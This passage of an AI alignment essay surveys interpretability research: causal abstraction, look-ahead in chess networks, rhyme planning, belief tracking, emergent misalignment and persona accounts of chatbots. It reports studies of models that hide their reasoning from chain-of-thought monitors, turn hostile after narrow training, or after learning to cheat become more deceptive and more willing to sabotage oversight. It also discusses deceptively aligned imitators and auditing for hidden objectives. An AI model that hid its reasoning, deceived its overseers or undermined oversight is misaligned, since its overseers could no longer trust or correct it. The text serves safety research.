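Causal abstraction tests a whole proposed algorithm. Suppose the imitator reads a weight *w* from a memo, scores each schedule by *s* − *wh*, and picks the highest. It must choose between two schedules, written (*s*, *h*), which are (5, 0) and (10, 2). The model answers (5, 0) when given the overseer's memo, which sets *w* to 3, and (10, 2) when given her deputy's memo, which sets *w* to 1. Researchers copy the activations that they think hold *w* from the deputy's run into the overseer's run. If they are right, the model now answers (10, 2), even though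 its input still contains the overseer's memo.

They repeat this with many memos and menus, and with the algorithm's other variables, such as the scores. If the answers keep changing as the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Swapping *w* is also one way to make the edit the source definition requires.

### A chess network trained on a search

Chess offers a close working analogue of distilling an amplified overseer. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. For each position, the network gives a probability for every legal move (its policy) and a predicted result. The search uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and the predicted results to judge where they lead. The engine then plays the move that the search visited most often.

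Leela's developers train the policy to match the share of visits the search gives each move. If a search makes 800 visits and 640 of them go to a knight move, the training target for that move is 0.8. The search is like an overseer with many copies of the current model, because it is slower than the network and usually chooses better. Training a network on the search's choices corresponds to distillation. The analogy is imperfect because no human takes part and the programmers fixed the goal of winning in advance.

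Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a Leela network trained on searches by an earlier model. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) similarly describes a newer release, BT4, as only imitating recorded search statistics. The network Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without external search. It could do this by looking ahead internally or through a huge collection of habits, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight.

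Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best continuation. They discarded the puzzles a weaker Leela network could solve and the ones Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the activations on h4, where the rook would later land, affect the decision to play the knight to g6.

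For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted copy with one small change, such as an extra piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that simple heuristics were unlikely to explain the difference. They then patched activations from the corrupted position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the follow-up square reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

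The researchers also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the follow-up square back to the first move's destination. Cutting that connection, one number out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections had much less effect. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from using the follow-up square to compute what the piece would do there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

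Finally, a simple probe identified the follow-up square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

These results are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in positions like these. The filtering favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. An inner search has to compare options, so look-ahead along a single line doesn't show that Leela runs one.

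### Comparing lines and overriding them

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for evidence that Leela compares alternative lines of play. He used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the first square of one line made Leela favour the other line. Patching the square of a later move often did the same, which suggests that later moves in a line affect Leela's choice between the two. Using a probe, Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy was low at that distance. He couldn't determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

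*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks BT4's activations into features, patterns that often have one recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square", and traces which features drive each candidate move. The 100 most influential features for each of the top two moves overlapped by only about 7%, and by less than 2% when BT4 clearly preferred one move. BT4 therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel. Such evaluation is closer to search, though the final comparison may just be the output stage turning scores into probabilities.

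Irrelevant details of a position can also disrupt the computation. In one position, BT4 gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 29%, behind a pawn capture at 36%. The cause was one of its own pawns, which had no bearing on the mate. When Lin and colleagues removed the feature that detected this pawn, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91%.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more serious complication in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They passed each layer's activations through the output stage to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but no longer did in the final output.

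They repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the mechanism worked much as before. The late layers, however, increasingly favoured safe moves over attacks and sacrifices. When they shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They also ran the search that would have produced the training targets for these positions. It gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the targets would have favoured that move if the positions had come up in training.

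Leela can therefore look ahead, find the amplified overseer's answer, and give a different one. Likewise, an engineer who found a faithful simulation inside an imitator couldn't assume that the simulation determines the output. In Leela, the override looks more like a habit than a rival goal, since caution helps in most games. In another model, the override might be a second search with its own standard.

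### Networks trained on human players

Maia networks learn from people instead of from a search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced a separate Maia network for each band of player ratings, trained to predict a human's next move. Later versions take the rating as an input. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues report in *Chessformer* (2026) that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves on a standard test. They also use the same architecture in Leela, so one design can learn to imitate either people or a search that beats them.

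A model that imitates a weak chess player well has to make that player's mistakes. It could fail to represent the danger the player misses, or represent it and blunder anyway. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this in Maia-2, using more than a million positions where the network blunders at low rating settings but finds the best move at high ones. Their probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats and king safety, were about 96% accurate, and this hardly changed with the rating.

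Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which contains 8.2% of the parameters, to choose the best move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves in new positions from 14.4% to 82.8%. Strengthening features related to the relevant concept, without retraining, raised it to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%.

Maia-2 seems to have information that a weak player would lack and to keep it from determining the move. An imitator of the overseer would need to do something similar if it knew that a bridge bearing was about to fail and she didn't. But the retraining shows only that a new output layer can use Maia-2's chess information, not that Maia-2 works out the best move and then rejects it. Jiao and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't locate the mechanism that normally adjusts its play.

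In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) disabled each attention head in Maia-3, one at a time, at rating settings from 700 to 2500. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered most were deeper in the network. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth increased by about half a layer, or by 0.88 layers if the attacking piece was a knight.

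This is weak evidence that the network plans further ahead when it imitates stronger players, because blunders and quiet moves also shifted deeper, and checkmates in three moves shifted no more than checkmates in one. The experiment does show that changing the description of the player reorganizes the computation.

### Why chess doesn't show whose goal it is

Suppose researchers found a complete search in Maia-3 that ranks moves by the chance of winning. A faithful simulation would rank moves that way because the player wants to win. A proxy search with winning as its fixed objective would produce the same ranking, and so would a model whose own ultimate goal was to win. Even a perfect map of the search's comparisons couldn't distinguish these cases if every player in the training data had the same goal.

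The rating setting doesn't help much, because it changes how well the simulated player plays, but she still wants to win. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it changes the planner but not the reward function. Leela doesn't help much either, because the tree search it imitates also ranks moves by how likely they are to win.

Researchers could also compare players with different goals. Suppose the training data included labelled games in which parents try to lose to their children. Researchers could run the model on the same position with and without the parent's label, then swap the activations that seem to represent the player's goal. If the model is a faithful simulation, the ordinary player it simulates should then choose the parent's moves. A search that always aims to win would have to reach those moves another way, perhaps by finding the best move and avoiding it. Like editing the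 overseer's represented goals, this swap wouldn't identify an imitation-seeking optimizer.

### Rhymes planned in advance

Language models also seem to plan in some tasks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. Its line ended with "like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The paper bases its definition of planning on this example, and requires that the model represent a future word early and that this representation influence the words leading up to it.

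Results from open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents the goal word in advance, from backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words that lead to the goal word.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found forward planning but not backward planning in Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme in the second line and the words leading up to it. But when the researchers gave the models those new words without changing any features, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words evidently did little to prepare for the new rhyme.

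In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested more than ten model sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Patching those activations affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break had almost no effect. A researcher who used only probes would have credited many of these models with a plan they don't use.

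*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested 8,640 composed lines and also found no rhyme plan at the line break in small open models. One explanation it offers is that models below a certain size choose the rhyme only when they write it. It describes the earlier result as "not recovered" rather than refuted. These studies may disagree partly over what counts as a plan, since the first rhyme word can influence a model that hasn't yet chosen the second.

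As in chess, the goal is shared. A poet wants the lines to rhyme, and a model that has learned rhyming as its own objective also optimizes for rhyme.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even a successful causal abstraction may not give the only explanation of a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found in tests that the usual standards of this research don't pick out a single explanation. Several circuits (parts of a network) could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could pass the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

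This matters for deciding whether a goal belongs to the simulated overseer or to the model itself. Suppose one team proposes that the model looks up how much the overseer minds harm and ranks schedules accordingly. Another proposes that the model has its own dislike of harm, which it adjusts after reading her memos. Both proposed algorithms contain a number *w* that the memos set and the ranking uses, so they predict the same result when somebody swaps *w*. Their predictions differ only if they also specify what else *w* affects, such as the model's prediction of her reply to a resident's complaint.

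A causal test needs an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually require this map to be linear, so that *w*, for example, would be a weighted sum of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be any function.

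A powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. It could extract the menu from a proxy search's activations, calculate the overseer's scores, and translate the result back into activations that produce the predicted answer. The proxy search would then be mistaken for a faithful simulation. Requiring the map to be linear prevents this, but relies on an assumption about how networks store information.

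That assumption has some support. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks. A simple map that keeps predicting the effects of new swaps is therefore still useful evidence that the network behaves like the proposed algorithm under those swaps, but it doesn't show that no other algorithm describes the network.

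*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) estimates whether two networks have the same interpretation without first finding out what that interpretation is. Developers might use this to check whether further training had changed how an imitator works, but two networks could share a mechanism that serves the wrong goal.

### Inspection by the amplified overseer

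In Christiano's plan, the overseer does much of this inspection with help from earlier models, and she trains the new model away from anything harmful they find.

For this to work, the overseer has to know everything that the model's computation could reasonably be said to know. This is roughly what Christiano means by an overseer being universal with respect to a computation. Suppose the imitator recommends an August closure because it predicts that the closure will bankrupt a particular contractor. An overseer who sees only that August has light traffic may approve the recommendation for the wrong reason.

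Hubinger's proposal for relaxed adversarial training uses such an overseer. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the model on them. It can't produce the city's signed order, so it fails on a model that misbehaves only when it receives one. In the relaxed version, an adversary only has to describe a kind of input, such as "a validly signed order". The overseer inspects the model and estimates how likely the model is to meet such an input and how likely it would then be to do something unacceptable. The training penalty is the product of these two probabilities, so if she puts them at 1% and 50%, the penalty is 0.005.

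The adversary no longer has to produce the signature, but the overseer has to predict how the model would act if it received one. If she can't read the model's internal state, she again has to guess from its behaviour.

One participant in the discussion of Krueger's argument about imitated planning suggested using a discriminator, a second model whose task is to tell the imitator's actions from the human's. With access to the imitator's internal states, the discriminator could detect a harmful plan and recognize that the human wouldn't act on it. The participant reasoned that detecting a plan is no harder than devising it, and that the discriminator is at least as capable as the imitator. Krueger disagreed with the framing. He didn't expect that, by the time developers needed imitators, they would have ones that an idealized discriminator couldn't tell from humans. He was asking what might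 go wrong with the systems developers would actually build.

The chess experiments count against the premise as stated. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because if Leela were looking ahead along some other line, that would be hard to show without knowing the line. A stronger chess engine could find a better plan in the same position, but that wouldn't show which plan Leela had represented, because finding a good plan and decoding another system's plan are different skills.

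Decoding can become much easier once someone knows which part of the network to examine. Jenner and colleagues based their probe on the attention head they had found, so the probe could read the follow-up square with a simple calculation. A discriminator that started as a copy of the imitator might have a similar advantage, because its activations would represent information in much the same way.

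The model also may not have devised the plan itself. Training may have found the plan over billions of small updates and stored it in the parameters, so that the model only has to carry it out. To match that effort, the overseer would have to be as capable as the whole training process, not just the model when it answers one question. The premise seems most plausible for plans that a model works out step by step while it answers, and least plausible for habits and goals it acquired in training.

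Finding a harmful plan inside the model also doesn't show whose plan it is, since a faithful simulation may work out the dishonest contractor's plan only to predict how the overseer would respond. If developers train the model never to represent such plans, the simulation will get worse, and the model may learn to represent them in ways the overseer can't read. The overseer needs to know how the plan affects the output, and Sandmann and colleagues showed that even a plan the network has worked out correctly may not determine its choice.

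### Deliberation written out as text

Inspection might be easier if the model did its planning in words. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An imitator trained on the overseer's written deliberations could compare the bridge schedules in text she can read. Sandmann and colleagues point out that training a model to reason this way can resemble Leela's training, in that the model guides a search over possible chains of thought and reinforcement learning then distills the successful ones back into the model.

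A model's chain of thought may leave out what decided its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

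Lindsey and colleagues found something similar by examining a model's activations. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a mathematics problem that it couldn't calculate and an answer suggested by a user. Internally, the model worked backwards from that answer to choose the intermediate step, although its written working appeared to run forwards.

In these tasks, the model can reach its answer without the text. By contrast, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) studied harmful tasks hard enough that the models had to reason in writing to complete them. The models could hide their intentions from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Long deliberation may therefore be easier to oversee than a quick answer, as long as the model needs the text and developers haven't trained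 it to make the text look harmless.

The overseer can test whether the written reasoning determines the model's answer by editing it. Suppose the model writes that harm counts three times as much as speed, then picks a plan with speed 5 and harm 0 over one with speed 10 and harm 2. If she changes "three times" to "the same" and has the model continue, it should switch to the second plan. If it still picks the first, something other than the written weighting is determining its choice.

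A written deliberation in the overseer's voice can also rest on knowledge she doesn't have. Jiao and colleagues cite work from 2026 on this problem in simulated students, whose novice-like answers may draw on things a real novice wouldn't know. Even when the text does determine the answer, it may not show whose goal the model serves. A deceptively aligned imitator that has to work out what the overseer would say can write out her reasoning, follow it to (5, 0), and give that answer for a reason it leaves out of the text.

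## Simulated people's goals and the model's own in language models

Developers first train a language model to continue text by many different people, which produces a base model. To predict what comes next in a speech or an argument, the model has to infer what the writer knows and wants, much as an imitator does with the overseer. Developers then turn the base model into a chatbot through post-training, which adjusts it to answer users as a helpful assistant would, partly by rewarding good answers. The resulting models are the closest thing to a large-scale test of whether a simulated person's goals stay separate from any goals of the model's own.

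### Goals that belong to a character

Early writers on AI safety discussed three kinds of advanced AI: agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a writer known as Janus argued in September 2022 that language models like GPT are none of these. In *Simulators*, Janus compares such a model to the laws of physics, which govern how people act and how rocks fall but don't share anyone's goals. Similarly, a language model can continue a speech by a pacifist or a general, but the goals in the speech are the speaker's, not the model's.

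Janus's simulator account applies only if the model is inner aligned, meaning that training for prediction produced a model that only predicts. A deceptively aligned imitator could continue both speeches just as well. The account therefore describes what a model without its own goal would be like, but doesn't show that any particular model lacks one.

Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) explains how goals get into the text. Each writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention based on them, and writes something to carry it out. A base model starts out uncommitted to any one set of beliefs, but the text so far narrows down who could have written it. If the writer claims that rutabagas are sentient, the model has to predict what else a person who believed that would say. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues made the related argument that chatbots play a role and that their apparent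 goals belong to the character.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines such a character, or persona, as the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across everything one speaker writes. The overseer may write bluntly to a contractor and gently to a resident, but she has one persona if her values are the same and the situation explains the difference in tone.

### What a character believes and what is true

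A simulation of the overseer has to leave out facts she doesn't know. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for separate representations of what is true and what a character believes. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and trained probes on the model's attention heads to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

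Probes could predict whether the statement was true from the activations of many heads. They predicted Noor's belief no better than chance from most heads, but with over 80% accuracy from a group in the middle layers.

Zhu and colleagues next shifted the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what characters believed. When a character had missed the change, Mistral answered correctly 33% of the time without any shift. Shifting the activations towards "she believes this" didn't help. Shifting them towards "she believes this and it is false" raised accuracy to 66%, while random shifts had no effect. When the character had seen the change, accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

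The same method raised the accuracy of another small model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, from 47% to 74% on stories where the character missed the change. But its accuracy on the other stories fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories where it got both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%. The shift seems to have helped Mistral distinguish the two situations, but mostly pushed DeepSeek towards answering with the outdated belief.

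Zhu and colleagues describe the representation of what is true as the model's own belief, but this representation might only be a record of what has happened in the story, which any narrator would need. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that an internal state can carry information about the world without being a belief, because beliefs must meet particular standards of correctness. The experiment shows that Mistral distinguishes Noor's view from the facts of the story, but it doesn't show that Mistral has a view of its own.

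*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how larger models connect a belief to a character. In a typical story given to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes her container holds, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it holds, even though the story states what is in it.

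Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model labels characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. It stores the labels for Carla and her container with the label for the second drink. When the question arrives, it uses the labels for Carla and her container to find the label "second drink", which it then uses to look up "coffee".

To test this, they wrote another story that put Carla first and gave her tea. They copied the model's activations just before the answer in that story into its run on the original. If the activations held the answer, the model would output "tea". If they held only a reference to the first drink, it would retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer". Copying activations from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", which was not the correct answer to either story. Copying them from layers after 56 produced "tea". The model had evidently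 identified the drink's position before retrieving the drink.

The researchers also changed whether one character could see the other. They took activations from a story where she could see the other character and copied them into one where she couldn't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink she would have seen. This is good evidence that the model uses information about who saw what to decide what each character believes. However, the stories are very simple, and the researchers used only 80, all of which the model already answered correctly.

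Goals have had less of this kind of testing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers ran Google's Gemma-3-27B with each of fifteen character descriptions and with no description. For each of the sixteen conditions, they estimated how much the model preferred each of 500 tasks. They selected characters whose preferences differed measurably from the default assistant's, so at least some of the descriptions changed what the model chose.

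This resembles editing the overseer's represented goals and checking whether the answers change to match. But the default assistant may be another character, so its preferences are not necessarily the model's own. A model could also combine each character's preferences with its own, as the mixed search does, and its choices would still change with the description.

### Narrow training that changes the whole character

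Like a description in the prompt, training can change the assistant's character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, while the original model rarely did so.

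The model also changed in ways unrelated to code. On a set of ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored, it gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. It sometimes said AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the change depends on the intent the replies imply, not only on their content. They found a similar effect in a base model, so the effect doesn't require post-training as an assistant.

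If an imitator generalizes in this way, a fault in its training data could change far more than the answers it directly affects. Suppose a clerk recorded the wrong schedule for a few hundred bridges, and each wrong schedule floods nearby houses. A habit-based imitator might learn to flood houses near bridges, while a model that simulates people might infer that the overseer doesn't care about residents and also give dangerous advice about road closures and gas leaks.

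In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. They also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries very little information about what sort of character to become, so they suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

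To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after the bad training, selected the 1,000 of 2.1 million whose activity had risen most, and strengthened each one in turn. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the toxic persona, responds in ordinary text mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the badly trained models behave better.

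OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that misaligned training also makes several features less active, and that raising their activity again could restore good behaviour. Suppressing many of these features in the original model did much less to misalign it. Misaligned training therefore seems both to introduce a bad character and to weaken the helpful one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's activations on questions before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers after it. This also suggests that the training builds on existing differences.

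The character can change in ways unrelated to malice. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training ten open models on brief reactions someone might have if they believed, for instance, that they were worthless or incapable. The models then answered a clinical questionnaire covering other effects of such beliefs, including what a person notices and whether they make an effort. Their answers moved towards the belief behind the reactions by 14 to 24 percentage points.

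Training in these experiments seems to have changed the model's picture of the assistant it is simulating, and none of these experiments shows that training gave a model a new inner objective. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and Wang and colleagues almost removed it with a little over a hundred examples of good code or good health advice. A model that had been searching for ways to serve a fixed goal might have been harder to change back.

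### The assistant as a selected character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, develop this idea into a general account of chatbots. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, Janus and Shanahan. On their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly deal with the Assistant, so to predict what a chatbot will do, one should ask about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one would with a character in a novel.

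The account predicts that training a model to give a certain answer will make it more like the kind of character who would give that answer. Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability to the Assistant being malicious, and assumes that a malicious programmer leaves a security flaw in half of all programs and an honest one in 1%. A single insecure program then raises the probability of malice to about 50%, and a second raises it to about 98%. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of programmer would include it, so the probability stays at 2%. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on insecure code does so little damage when the user requests the code.

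Taken literally, this calculation implies that after 6,000 examples the model should be almost certain that the Assistant is malicious or something similar, but Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time. Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to say that post-training only updates the model's beliefs about who is speaking.

Evidence from inside the models also supports the account. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these vectors to the activations produces the trait. System prompts, examples in the conversation and further training can all shift the model along the same directions, so training seems to change the character partly through the same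 mechanism as describing it in a prompt.

Marks and colleagues also describe an "Assistant Axis" that Lu and colleagues found. The Assistant sits at one end, close to helpful human professionals, and pushing a model toward the other end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant. Base models have the axis too, so post-training didn't create it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotional content equally well in base models and in models trained to follow instructions, which also suggests that post-training reuses what a model has already learned from prediction.

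The account is harder to test on odd behaviour. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the sum was correct, answered no, and then corrected itself. People rarely do this, so it looks like evidence against a human-like character. Marks and colleagues suggest that it is a failed simulation of the Assistant, like an actor's performance under contradictory stage directions. This may be right, but an account that can explain any strange behaviour as poor simulation needs other evidence that the model is simulating a character.

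### What might lie behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they set out several views of what else might contribute to it.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | What this predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals | The Assistant's traits explain all goal-directed behaviour |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate | Every answer sounds like some character, but the choice of character may serve another goal |
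| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | The Assistant's behaviour may bend towards the actor's goals |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant appears | The Assistant may change because the plot calls for it |
| Shoggoth | An agent whose goals may be nothing like a person's | The agent may override the Assistant or drop the role altogether |

The shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, is a common image for a language model that wears the Assistant as a mask. The shoggoth is close to a deceptively aligned imitator because it plays the character to serve its own goal. The operating system view treats the model much as Janus does and is the closest to a faithful simulation. An actor who always stays in character would be harmless, since the Assistant's goals would still determine every answer.

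Marks and colleagues give an example of how the router, which isn't one of the five imitators, could mislead an investigator. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could simulate Alice by default and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system conceals information it has, even though neither character is lying.

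An engineer who checked whether each simulated person's goals were honest would find nothing wrong with Alice or Bob. The same check could miss a problem in an imitator that has learned from the overseer and her deputy. The imitator might simulate both accurately but choose the deputy whenever the deputy's lower weight on harm leads to the fast schedule. Each search would serve a real person's goals, but the imitator would fail the stronger source definition because it chooses between the two people for speed.

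Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the Assistant to explain most behaviour. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has, and reusing its ability to simulate people is a simple way to produce a helpful assistant. However, networks that start from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone. They had no human characters to draw on, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without simulating anyone. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much longer post-training would leave more room for goals outside the Assistant. Informally, they did not have the impression that their account had become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

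### Writing outside the Assistant's turn

If a model has its own goals, they might show when it writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation with a user. The model continued the text as though the request were part of a data file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. The researchers take this as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, since the model usually shows no sign of consistent goals when it isn't writing as the Assistant.

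They also found exceptions. In one test, a user offers the model one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads means calculating the odds of a dice roll, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails means planning to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The text stops just before the user says how the coin landed, and the model has to continue the user's words. If the coin is fair, both tasks are equally likely.

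Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with five liked tasks and five disliked ones, and swapped which task went with heads. The model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it liked. Its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

This is their clearest evidence that preferences from post-training can affect text that isn't supposed to be the Assistant's, but it doesn't show whose preferences they are. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has come to want what the Assistant wants. On the narrative view, it has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have carried over to other characters, much as people's own opinions influence their guesses about others.

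Developers could use a similar test on an imitator. The overseer may hope that a coin toss will send her to the easier bridge inspection, but she knows that hoping doesn't affect the coin. If an imitator has to continue somebody else's report of the toss, a faithful simulation of her should give each side a probability of 50%. If it favours the easier inspection, a preference is affecting something other than the choices she would make. The test would show that something was wrong, but developers would still have to look inside the model to tell whether the cause might be the overseer's simulated preference or a separate goal.

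### Auditing a model for a goal nobody has noticed

Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. They trained models on mixtures of good and bad data and found that the feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

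Researchers found the feature by studying one kind of bad behaviour, but it also helped to reveal another. It was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy. They already knew what bad behaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model with a copy from just before a short period of training. They contrast this with audits in which investigators may have to discover a problem nobody has identified, citing Marks and colleagues' 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They tested one step towards such an audit by looking only at which features became more active on the training data, without using the questions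 that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but an investigator would then have had to recognize its importance from the kind of text that activates it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah think that such audits may continue to work on more advanced models. If a dangerous chatbot is simulating a dangerous character, the character will have familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, and the model will represent them much as it does when they appear in human writing. Auditors can then use human writing to find those representations. Anthropic already monitors probes for traits such as deception when it audits models before release.

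This reasoning assumes that the goal belongs to a character. A goal that reinforcement learning created from scratch might have no counterpart in human writing, and a probe for resentment wouldn't detect it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their evidence. Features that a model reuses from its base version may be easier to interpret than features it learned afterwards, which may make reuse look more common than it is. Some features exist only in the post-trained version, although in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

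### From an assistant to a copy of one overseer

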